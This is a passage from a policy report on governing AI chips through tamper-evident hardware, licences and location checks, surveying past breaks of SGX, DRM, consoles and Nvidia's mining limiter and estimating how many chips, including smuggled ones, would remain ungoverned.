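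Time and failures also limit physical attacks. If the difficult attack took a specialised machine one day per chip, 100 machines would need almost three years to unlock 100,000 chips. If one attempt in five at the easier attack ruined the chip, the attacker would need 125,000 chips to end up with 100,000 unlocked ones. Counting the ruined chips, the average cost per unlocked chip would rise from $5,200 to about $14,000.

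Even an expensive attack may be worthwhile for an owner who cannot get chips any other way. With $1 billion, the secret project described earlier could do the research, buy about 12,250 chips at $30,000 each and unlock them all by the difficult method. At the rate used in earlier examples, those chips could complete a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation training run in less than a month. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. His claim seems right for delicate laboratory work but less certain for cruder changes to a circuit board. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres.

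An attacker who finds a software flaw can copy the exploit to every chip, so the work of breaking one chip does not have to be repeated for the others. A shared secret creates the same weakness. If all chips used one key to decrypt their firmware, the owner would need to extract it only once. Separate keys do not fully solve the problem if they all protect identical firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that one employee of the manufacturer could leak the decrypted version, which might then run on every chip.

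The maker can fix some firmware flaws with an update, if owners install it, but usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon. Replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The security experts interviewed for that paper said hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. They also said companies that pay for reports of flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, which is little for a flaw that could unlock 100,000 chips.

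The cost-per-chip argument also doesn't apply to secrets such as a model's weights, because an attacker could steal them by compromising a single chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore calls for accelerators that protect models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. A chip secure enough to enforce a licence across a large cluster could still fall short of that requirement.

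### Seals and inspections

Tamper-evident hardware only has to ensure that a later inspection would reveal a break-in, not prevent one. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be faster and simpler to build than ones that respond to tampering, because they probably don't need a battery or a way to disable the chip. Data centres usually have cameras already, which could help protect the enclosures' seals.

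Nuclear inspectors use seals and surveillance to detect tampering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's round-the-clock surveillance and its more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment at nuclear facilities. Ansari considers this a better model for AI treaties than tamper-proofing. Some seals from the Cold War can apparently be defeated, but secretly defeating thousands of them on camera, and skillfully enough to pass inspection, would be much harder than defeating one.

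Inspectors could check a random sample of chips, as in the search for undeclared training runs. If an owner had tampered with a tenth of the chips, 29 checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it. If a check recognised tampering only half the time, inspectors would need 59 checks for the same chance. The owner might report the altered chips as lost, so inspectors would also have to treat an unusual number of missing chips as suspicious. To protect the owner's secrets, the host's staff could accompany inspectors throughout, as in nuclear arms control.

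The advantages of tamper evidence depend on inspectors having access to the chips. An owner who refuses inspectors reveals that something may be wrong, but the chips keep working. The draft treaty would require owners to power off chips when verification is inadequate, but inspectors would need access to confirm that too. A broken seal does not deter someone using smuggled chips. Tamper evidence therefore suits treaty members and known data centres, while export controls need chips that stay locked after they go missing.

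*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes tamper-proof chips as, in effect, tamper-evident chips with built-in enforcement. It rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they would take one to five years. The estimate is very uncertain, and once an enclosure worked, it would still take time to show that it could withstand skilled attackers.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

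Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, but a Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. A rack of 72 would have to remove about 86 kilowatts from the GPUs alone. If a protective enclosure fits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and payment-terminal rules treat such openings as routes for attack. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

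Sealing a whole rack is easier than developing a small enclosure for each chip design, but it makes repairs harder. If 5% of a rack's 72 chips failed each year, it would lose three or four, and ideally nobody would be able to open it to replace them. The manufacturer could include spares, which suits racks whose chips all connect through central switches better than Google's grid layout, where one failure disrupts the routes between other chips. Sealing the whole rack also makes an attack cheaper per chip. If breaking in cost $50,000 and gave access to all 72 chips, that would be about $700 each.

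False alarms could make owners reject even a secure design. With one false alarm per chip per century, an owner of 100,000 chips would have about three a day. If each alarm erased a key, staff would have to restore the chip's credentials through a procedure that an attacker could not imitate. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $30 million a year. An enclosure that disables the chip when it detects tampering therefore needs far more reliable sensors than one that only records a possible break-in for an inspector to examine.

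### Tampering before delivery

Seals and sensors do not protect against a weakness already in the chip when its maker sealed it. Ansari considers such weaknesses the more serious threat from states, because a change to the design, the packaging or the factory's process could affect a whole production run. As with a software flaw, unlocking each additional chip would then cost almost nothing.

The risk is greater for a treaty, since the states under inspection may want to help design the hardware to ensure it has no backdoor. Petrie and Aarne warn that one of them could use this access to introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that fails against one particular kind of laser. A participant could also divert some chips before the factory adds their protection.

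Auditors can take chips apart, image them and compare the images with the design. If every chip in a run contained the same alteration, examining one could reveal it, provided the auditors recognised the alteration. If only one chip in 1,000 had been altered, they would need to examine 2,995 for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 per chip, the examination would destroy about $90 million worth of chips.

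## The record of trusted execution, DRM, game consoles and mining limiters

No determined owner has yet tried to defeat a governance mechanism on an AI chip, but many have attacked restrictions on other devices. Chip makers, film studios and console makers have spent three decades trying to restrict what people can do with their own hardware. Attackers defeated most of the best-known protections, taking from 19 days to more than 12 years.

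### Intel SGX and its successors on servers

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015 to let a PC run code in an enclave, a small trusted execution environment that even the PC's owner was not supposed to be able to read. About three years later, researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract SGX's attestation keys. Ansari lists Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe as evidence that enclaves are hard to secure in practice. Broadly, attackers obtained secrets through side effects of the processor's work or by inducing faults.

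Intel repaired these flaws with processor updates and new attestation keys, so verifiers could reject machines that lacked the updates. SGX stayed usable, but secrets were exposed before each repair. Intel later dropped SGX from its PC processors, so honest owners of PCs without it could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, which had required SGX.

The server versions have a different weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel adopted a weaker form of memory encryption to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Designers of AI chips face similar pressure because those chips also have large, fast memories.

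In October 2025 the same researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server's memory could extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for a similar setup in earlier work. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had come out weeks earlier but worked on an older type of memory.

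The attack undermined GPU attestation through the CPU, without extracting any secret from a GPU. It worked because Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, the researchers told SecurityWeek. With a forged CPU report, they could pass off a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own and run AI workloads without protection. A GPU's signed report is still good evidence about that GPU's firmware. But if the server's owner is hostile, a regulator can't rely on the combined report to show which machine is using the GPU or what software is sending it work. This is a serious problem for any plan in which developers use today's trusted execution environments to prove claims about training runs.

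Intel and AMD both responded to the TEE.fail research on 28 October 2025. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no planned mitigations. Nvidia learned of the problem in June and acknowledged it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

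Vendors sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, and the company released updates for it in December 2025. Some attacks don't need physical access. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software attack that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports.

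The available workarounds for physical attacks mostly involve establishing who has the machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposes that the organisation managing a server sign a certificate for its CPU's unique identifier. Checking the certificate adds only about five milliseconds. The certificate is useful to a bank that trusts its cloud provider to guard the server, but a regulator may suspect the organisation that signed it. A treaty inspectorate could issue the certificates itself, but it would have to ensure that nobody tampered with the servers between visits.

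Blockchain networks are perhaps the closest parallel to AI chip governance, because some of them let strangers join with any server that passes attestation. Secret Network, one of these, gave the same master key to the enclaves of all its validators (the computers that process its transactions). Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking a single node, which broke confidentiality across the whole network.

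### Discs and streaming

Film studios use digital rights management (DRM) to stop people from copying films they can watch. DVDs, introduced in 1996, carried encrypted films that only licensed players were supposed to decrypt. Weak encryption and a poorly protected key in one software player let programmers write a free decryption tool in 1999. The studios could not fix the encryption without making new discs unplayable on existing players.

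The designers of Blu-ray and HD DVD learned from this. Their system, which went on sale in 2006, could put new keys on new discs and shut out a compromised player. Attackers extracted keys from software players before the end of that year. The licensing body replaced the exposed keys in 2007, and the replacement worked as designed, but attackers found new keys within weeks.

Streaming services can respond faster because viewers connect to their servers every time they watch. Many of them use Google's Widevine, which has a software version and one backed by security hardware. In January 2019 the researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken the software version by exploiting a weakness in how it protected its keys. Google can replace that software over the internet, and services commonly reserve their highest resolutions for devices with the hardware version. Pirated copies of popular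 programmes still appear online soon after release.

DRM was still not a complete commercial failure. DVD sales kept growing for years after 1999, most customers never copied a disc, and manufacturers still had to obtain a licence and follow its rules to sell a player legally. DRM also has a harder task than a limit on computing, because once someone extracts a film from one device, anyone can copy it for free, whereas someone who unlocks one AI chip usually gains only that chip.

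### The PSP, the Switch and the Xbox One

Console makers want their machines to run only software they have signed, mainly to prevent piracy. Consoles resemble licensed AI chips more closely than discs do, because the maker controls the chip, the firmware and the online service, while the customer owns the device.

Sony's handheld PSP went on sale in December 2004, and by mid-2005 hobbyists were running their own programs on it through flaws in its firmware. Sony kept patching the flaws, and new games required the updated firmware, but owners then found ways to go back to older versions. Pure Xbox (2026) cites the PSP as a notable example of a console whose security was broken while it was still on sale.

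The security of Nintendo's Switch console lasted 13 months. In April 2018, researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of its Nvidia processor. No update could change that code, so the nearly 18 million consoles already sold remained vulnerable. Nintendo fixed the flaw in newly made consoles and could ban modified ones from its online service.

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013 with a dedicated security processor, and numerous attempts to defeat its protections failed over more than 12 years. At a conference in March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a fault-injection method that allowed unsigned code to run. According to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”, Has Finally Been Hacked* (2026), the method also gives access to the security processor, which makes it possible to decrypt games and firmware. TweakTown's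 *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) adds that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, but the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

The protection had served its purpose by then, because Microsoft had replaced the console in 2020. According to the flexHEG reports' estimates, a mechanism that held for even half as long as this one would outlast the period in which older AI chips stay useful for frontier work.

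Attackers' lack of interest probably accounts for some of those 12 years. The Xbox One sold less well than its main rival, and from 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack it. The owner of a smuggled AI chip would have no such authorized option. Still, the case is the best public evidence that a company can sell millions of devices to potential attackers and keep the devices locked for as long as it needs to.

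### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to stop customers from using its GPUs for a particular purpose. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that gamers wanted. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the new RTX 3060 would detect when it was being used to mine Ethereum, then the main currency people mined with GPUs, and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia later called cards with the limiter Lite Hash Rate (LHR) models.

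Checks between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware protected the limiter. XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* recounts Nvidia's assurance that owners could not escape the limiter by installing an older driver. But the card went on sale on 25 February, and by 16 March Nvidia itself had released a driver for developers that lifted the limiter in some configurations.

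The signature checks worked correctly in accepting the driver, since Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that it had no expiry date and that people would keep sharing it. The damage was limited because some other checks still worked and because the driver was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux.

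An offline licensing scheme could have the same kind of accident if its issuer signed the wrong firmware. Approvals that expire would limit the harm. If each firmware version needed a new approval every 30 days, an owner could use the faulty version for at most 30 days after its last approval.

In May 2021 Nvidia responded with a revised limiter, extending the restriction to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards but not to those it had already sold, according to NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Developers of mining software gradually found ways around its detection. They recovered 70% of full speed by August 2021, and all of it on most models after about a year, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. A third version, on two later models, was soon about 90% undone. Miners could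 also use a card's full capacity by mining Ethereum and another currency at the same time.

Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, about a month after Ethereum ended GPU mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) notes that the driver's release notes didn't mention the change. The omission hardly mattered to gamers, but a government relying on a limit in another country's chips would want to know if the signer had lifted it.

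It is hard to say how much the limiter achieved. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. At that rate, a miner would recover the card's $329 list price in about 66 days. This would take about 132 days if the limiter halved the profit, or about 94 days at 70% speed. The limiter therefore made these cards a worse investment, but not an obviously bad one while mining stayed that profitable.

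DV Hardware's *NVIDIA sold fewer Crypto mining GPUs than expected* reports that 80% of Nvidia's gaming cards carried the mining limiter in one quarter. But nobody knows how many cards miners would have bought without it. According to GameSpot's *Nvidia Doesn't Believe Crypto Mining Is The Reason For GPU Shortages*, Nvidia's finance chief said gaming sales would probably have been the same without mining. If so, even a perfect limiter would have done little to ease the shortage.

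### The cases compared

| System | Time until defeat | Kind of failure | Repair | Achieved meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX on PCs | About three years | Leaks and induced faults | Updates and new keys, several times | Protected secrets on updated machines between flaws |
| Enclaves on recent Intel servers | Under two years | Physical access to memory | None for existing processors | Still protect against most remote attackers |
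| DVD | Three years | Exposed key and weak encryption | None for existing players | Control over licensed players; little copying by most customers |
| Blu-ray and HD DVD | Under a year | Keys exposed in software players | New keys on new discs, soon exposed too | Brief protection for new releases |
| Widevine, software version | Public break in 2019 | Weakly protected keys | Updates over the internet | Kept casual users from copying streams |
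| PSP | About six months | Flaws in firmware | Updates, which owners could reverse | Short delay before piracy |
| Switch | 13 months | Flaw in permanent start-up code | Newly made consoles only | Protection during the first year of sales |
| Xbox One | Over 12 years | Induced faults | None for the original model | Protection for its whole time as Microsoft's main console |
| Lite Hash Rate | 19 days, then about a year for the revised version | Maker's mistake, then software workarounds | Revised limiter on newly made cards | Lower mining profits; effect on supply unknown |

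The attacks in the table differ in how easily they can be repeated, which the times don't show. A miner could download an unlocked driver in minutes, and a workaround for one card worked on thousands, whereas anyone using Gaasedelen's attack has to repeat it on each console.

### How far the cases transfer to AI chips

AI chips cost far more than game consoles, and there are fewer of them. Hobbyists can buy a second-hand console and spend years trying to break it, but few will risk a $30,000 H100. This should reduce the number of attackers, but also the number of researchers who might find a flaw and report it. Academics discovered the server-memory attack and told Intel six months before they published. A company or state that found a similar flaw in a licensing mechanism would have a strong incentive to keep it secret and use it.

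Attackers would also gain more from unlocking AI chips. Removing the mining limiter from an RTX 3060 was worth perhaps $2.50 a day. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, unlocking one that would otherwise stop is worth up to $48 a day, and unlocking 100,000 is worth up to $4.8 million a day. At that rate, attackers would recover the $20 million research budget in the earlier example in less than a week.

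Inspectors could in principle watch AI chips at declared data centres, whereas console makers cannot watch consoles in customers' homes. But a data centre's own staff can work on thousands of identical machines without attracting attention.

Most of the attackers in these cases were hobbyists, academics or small software firms, and one group needed only $1,000 worth of equipment. A state would have laboratories, recruits inside the chip maker, and patience, and it could ignore the legal threats that companies use against people who sell tools for breaking DRM. Protections that failed against the smaller attackers would almost certainly fail against a state. The Xbox One held off hobbyists for 12 years, but that is weaker evidence that it could have resisted a state, because a national laboratory might have broken it within a year.

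The mining limiter Lite Hash Rate is a discouraging precedent for restrictions on particular workloads, such as a ban on training above some size. It had to recognise one type of computation, and miners defeated it largely by disguising or changing that computation. It is a weaker guide to licences, which don't have to recognise a type of computation, although it otherwise looks like the closest match because it involved the same company, the same kind of chip and owners with large fleets and a profit motive.

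### Failures that people hear about

These cases overrepresent failures, because journalists report breaks of famous devices but rarely report that an obscure device remains unbroken. Suppose attackers defeat 20 of 100 protected products. If all 20 failures make the news but only four of the 80 successes do, a reader will see a failure rate of 83% instead of the true 20%. Some payment terminals and bank security modules may well be unreported successes, including the four Level 4 devices with no publicly reported break.

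However, a system may have no public break because attackers tried and failed, because the prize was too small for them to try, or because they succeeded and kept it secret, as a state that could read a rival's protected data would. Any survey before March 2026 would have counted the Xbox One as unbroken, so some systems that count as unbroken today will probably be broken later.

The two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody has the data to say which is larger. A better estimate would require listing protected products before anyone knew which would be broken, and recording how hard people tried to break each one. For AI chips, paying outside laboratories to attack prototypes would be more informative than either estimate, provided the sponsors agreed in advance to publish both failed and successful attempts.

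## Cost, timing and coverage of existing, new and ungoverned chips

A mechanism governs only the chips that carry it, however well it resists attack. Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply that in July 2026 the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 44 million Nvidia H100s. As far as the public record shows, none of those chips had a working licence check, a tamper-proof meter or a guarantee processor. Governments could try to add mechanisms to existing chips, or wait until new, governed chips outnumber them.

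### Four ways to reach a chip

Software on the host computer is the quickest option. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that software-only location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the cost of location checks feasible but non-trivial. Its proposal includes physical inspections to follow up leads, which may explain some of the difference between the two assessments.

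Host software can also keep records of training. In 2025 two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were developing software that uses keys in the CPU and GPU to sign a record of the code and data in a training run. But host software cannot enforce a rule, because the owner can run other software instead.

Signed firmware can enforce a licence requirement once it is on the chip. Petrie estimates that writing a firmware licence check would take three to six months, not counting the time needed to get owners to install it. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining firmware with host software. The firmware would demand a periodic licence, which the issuer would grant only after auditors had received satisfactory records of past use. They also note that several companies make the components on an accelerator board, so one of them might be able to supply the firmware without the main chip designer's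 help.

An added board can use connections that servers already have. Each tray in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack has eight slots for storage drives, and a guarantee processor might fit in a spare one. Another candidate is the plug-in module that manages the server, which operators can replace without changing the motherboard. It already receives power readings, but it is not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Since outside firms could make these parts, Petrie and Aarne think retrofits would be especially useful if countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips needed to join a treaty at short notice.

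New silicon can include any of the mechanisms, and the buyer cannot decline it except by buying something else.

| Route | Possible features | Delay | Cost | How an owner could decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Telemetry, location checks, signed training records | Months | Under $1 million for one location scheme; usually little slowdown | Stop it, or run something else |
| Signed firmware for deployed chips | Licences, simple meters | Three to six months to write a licence check | Mostly engineering; slowdown unknown | Keep the old version |
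| Added board or enclosure | Guarantee processor, encrypted traffic, tamper detection | Two to four years if integration is easy | Parts and labour for every server; about 0.5% of computing power to encrypt PCIe traffic | Refuse installation, or unplug an unprotected board |
| New silicon | All of these, plus off-switches throughout the chip | One to four years to change all leading designs | Design work; about 0.5% of chip area for off-switches; 3–11% of computing power to encrypt faster links | Keep old chips, or buy from an exempt supplier |

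### How long new silicon would take

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al.) estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full mechanism, and that the mechanism would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Ansari still used this estimate in April 2026, and warned that chip production may not stay concentrated enough for hardware governance for much longer than that.

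Petrie and Aarne later estimated that new silicon would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. The upper end is similar to that of the earlier estimate, but Aarne worked on both, so the two are not independent. The length of the design stage is mostly guesswork, since Nvidia does not publish its schedules. Petrie and Aarne cite unofficial reports that a major change to a chip's architecture takes three years from design to rollout. That time has to include verification, in which engineers simulate and test a design before manufacture. The design stage could take longer if a government wanted its own auditors to check the security circuits too.

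Based on Aarne and colleagues' estimate, if work started in December 2026, the first governed chips would go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and governed chips would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### What the mechanisms would cost

Developing a working flexHEG might cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little by the industry's standards. That would buy only about 300 to 3,300 H100s at $30,000 each.

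Lost performance could cost far more. If encryption took 3% of the computing power of a stock equal to 44 million H100s, the loss would equal 1.3 million H100s, or about $40 billion at the same price. That dollar figure is probably too high, because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar. The lost computing power would still be about twice the central estimate of the amount smuggled into China through 2025. Applying the mechanism only to exports would reduce the loss. According to *AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A 3% loss on the remaining 28% would equal about 370,000 H100s.

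Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept a cost increase of up to 20% if the scheme had high-level support, compared with 1–2% in typical conditions. On a $30,000 chip, those increases would be up to $6,000 and $300–600, respectively.

### How fast governed chips would take over

Suppose installed computing power grows *g*-fold each year, every new chip is governed, and no old chip retires. The ungoverned stock then stays the same size while the total grows around it, so after *t* years:

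ungoverned share = *g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

If the total doubles every year, the ungoverned share falls to 50%, 25% and then 12.5%.

The total has recently grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 it put annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Another commonly quoted figure measures sales instead of the stock. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales and the stock would grow at the same rate if growth were perfectly steady, but their rates can differ after a surge like the one in 2023.

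If computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the ungoverned share would fall below 10% in about two years and five months, and to about 2% after the four years that Aarne and colleagues allow for deployment. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, 20% would be ungoverned after four years. A slowdown is plausible, since Petrie and Aarne note that continued exponential growth after 2030 would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

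Nvidia's switch to Hopper chips fits the formula well. According to Epoch AI, Hopper chips supplied 3% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips in early 2023. By late 2024 total computing power had grown about fourfold, so the formula predicts that older chips would supply about a quarter of it, close to the actual 23%. However, customers wanted Hopper because it was much faster than its predecessor. A mechanism would spread as quickly only if it came with a similarly attractive new generation of chips and all the major designers adopted it at about the same time.

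If firmware updates to existing chips brought 60% of their computing power under control on the day governed chips went on sale, the ungoverned share would start at 40%. New sales alone would take about a year to reduce it to that level.

The formula also gives only a share, so it doesn't show how much delay adds to the ungoverned stock. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year from July 2026 and the first governed chips went on sale in July 2028, the ungoverned stock would by then be equivalent to about 300 million H100s.

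### One exempt supplier

If an exempt supplier provides a fraction *s* of all new computing power, the ungoverned share becomes:

*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*<sup>−*t*</sup>

This never falls below *s*, however long regulators wait.

| Years after governed chips go on sale | Stock doubles every year | Stock grows 2.6-fold | Stock grows 2.6-fold, 10% of new computing power exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 45% |
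| 2 | 25% | 15% | 23% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.7% | 15% |

After three years, an exempt supplier with a tenth of the market would nearly triple the ungoverned share. The supplier's market share might also grow if buyers who disliked the mechanism switched to its chips.

American suppliers could be exempt as well as Chinese ones. For example, a US rule that named only Nvidia would leave out Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in one quarter of 2026.

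A worldwide average is also a poor guide to any one country. If a country relied entirely on exempt and smuggled chips, nearly all its computing power would remain ungoverned even if the ungoverned share worldwide fell to 5%.

### Chips already sold

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the largest designers have delivered, using their revenue, their prices, and analyst and media reports. It converts the totals to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. For most estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia's chips and least certain for Amazon's.

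The published totals are not fully consistent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of more than 15 million in January 2026. Liang's article reported in August that about 60 very large data centres had the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed total, which implies a total of about 44 million. Growth from 15 million to 44 million would take more than a year at 2.6-fold a year, so the counts probably cover different dates or different sets of chips. Liang's 12 million also includes sites under construction. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, which would have grown to about 38 million by July. A total of around 40 million is therefore reasonable, but could easily be off by several million.

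The sales count includes chips not yet installed and does not subtract retired ones. Epoch AI expects retirements to make little difference, because chips sold in the last two years would make up most of the total even if none ever wore out. The count leaves out chips from smaller designers. It also covers only dedicated AI accelerators, so it would miss consumer graphics cards converted for data-centre use.

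The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that earlier generations of chips remained in use for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still mainly used Hopper chips, even though Blackwell chips provided nearly twice as much computing power overall. If the last ungoverned generation went on sale in 2028, developers might still be training frontier models on it in 2032.

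### Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. This figure includes imports, so it is better read as an upper limit on the share from Chinese-made chips. A separate Epoch AI count of chip ownership groups together the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought. The distinction between imported and Chinese-made chips matters for governance because the United States could require a mechanism in exported Nvidia chips but not in Huawei's.

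Production targets give a rough idea of China's domestic share. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025. If each had half the computing power of an H100, they would add 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1% of the world's stock at the end of that year. The number of working chips may differ from the target, and Epoch AI describes the domestic supply as prone to defects and divided among many developers. The figure also excludes chips from other Chinese designers.

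Not all of Huawei's chips were made in China. CSIS reports an allegation that the company obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If TSMC had been required to put a mechanism in every AI chip it made, those chips might have been governed too.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This suggests that clusters of Chinese-made chips still had far less computing capacity than the largest American clusters, though the total number of chips in China can't be inferred from one site.

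### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. The sales count already includes these chips, so adding the smuggling estimate to it would count them twice.

The estimate blends two calculations. The first starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing, nearly 90% of them in two cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounted doubtful allegations and assumed that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public, which gave a median of 530,000. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in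 China's grey market by how many chips each might sell, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves, which gives a median of 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest input to the diversion estimate. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and if the true rate were 50% instead of 25%, the estimate would roughly halve. Many of the allegations also remain unproven in court.

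Other researchers have reached similar totals, but their methods overlap. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. A ChinaTalk analyst extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model in its grey-market calculation.

Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the servers behind the $3.2 billion gap held the same mix of chips as the alleged Supermicro shipments, they would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some of these chips may also appear in the indictments.

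None of these figures covers 2026, and smuggling has continued. In September, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, described active routes through universities and Southeast Asia. In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to a congressman quoted in Gioino (2026). The estimates also leave out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. US rules generally allow such renting, and a licence tied to a chip's location would not stop it.

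### Which goals survive partial coverage

A developer that wants to prove something about one training run needs governed chips only in the cluster that runs it. Chips outside that cluster matter only if the developer also has to prove that it trained nothing elsewhere.

Mechanisms also work against smuggling when only some chips have them. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, neither of which requires a mechanism on every chip. Covering only new chips could have a large effect because smuggling has grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimates of smuggled computing power are about 160,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. If every chip sold from January 2025 had stopped working once diverted, the smuggled stock might have stayed close to its 2024 level. Smugglers would probably have made up some of the difference with older chips,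 whose price would have risen.

Limits on the size of training runs are easier to undermine, because they depend on how much ungoverned computing power one developer can assemble. At the rate used in earlier examples, 1% of a stock of 44 million H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a week. A limit of 10<sup>28</sup> would be much easier to protect, since the same chips would need almost two years to reach it. Limits are also easier to protect if the ungoverned chips are scattered among many owners. One Chinese vendor described an order for 2,000 chips, and a buyer with that many H100s would need about four years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

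A worldwide pause in AI development would need to cover almost all AI chips. If every chip sold from July 2026 were governed and the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a pause in July 2029 would stop 94% of that computing power. The other 6% would still equal 44 million H100s, so governments would have to find and shut down the older data centres by other means.

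## Who holds the keys, and the fear of kill switches and backdoors

A smuggler with thousands of licensed chips could keep them all running by stealing the issuer's signing key instead of attacking each chip, because a chip accepts any licence with a valid signature. Whoever holds the key can issue valid licences for every chip that trusts it, and the legitimate issuer can stop those chips by declining to renew their licences.

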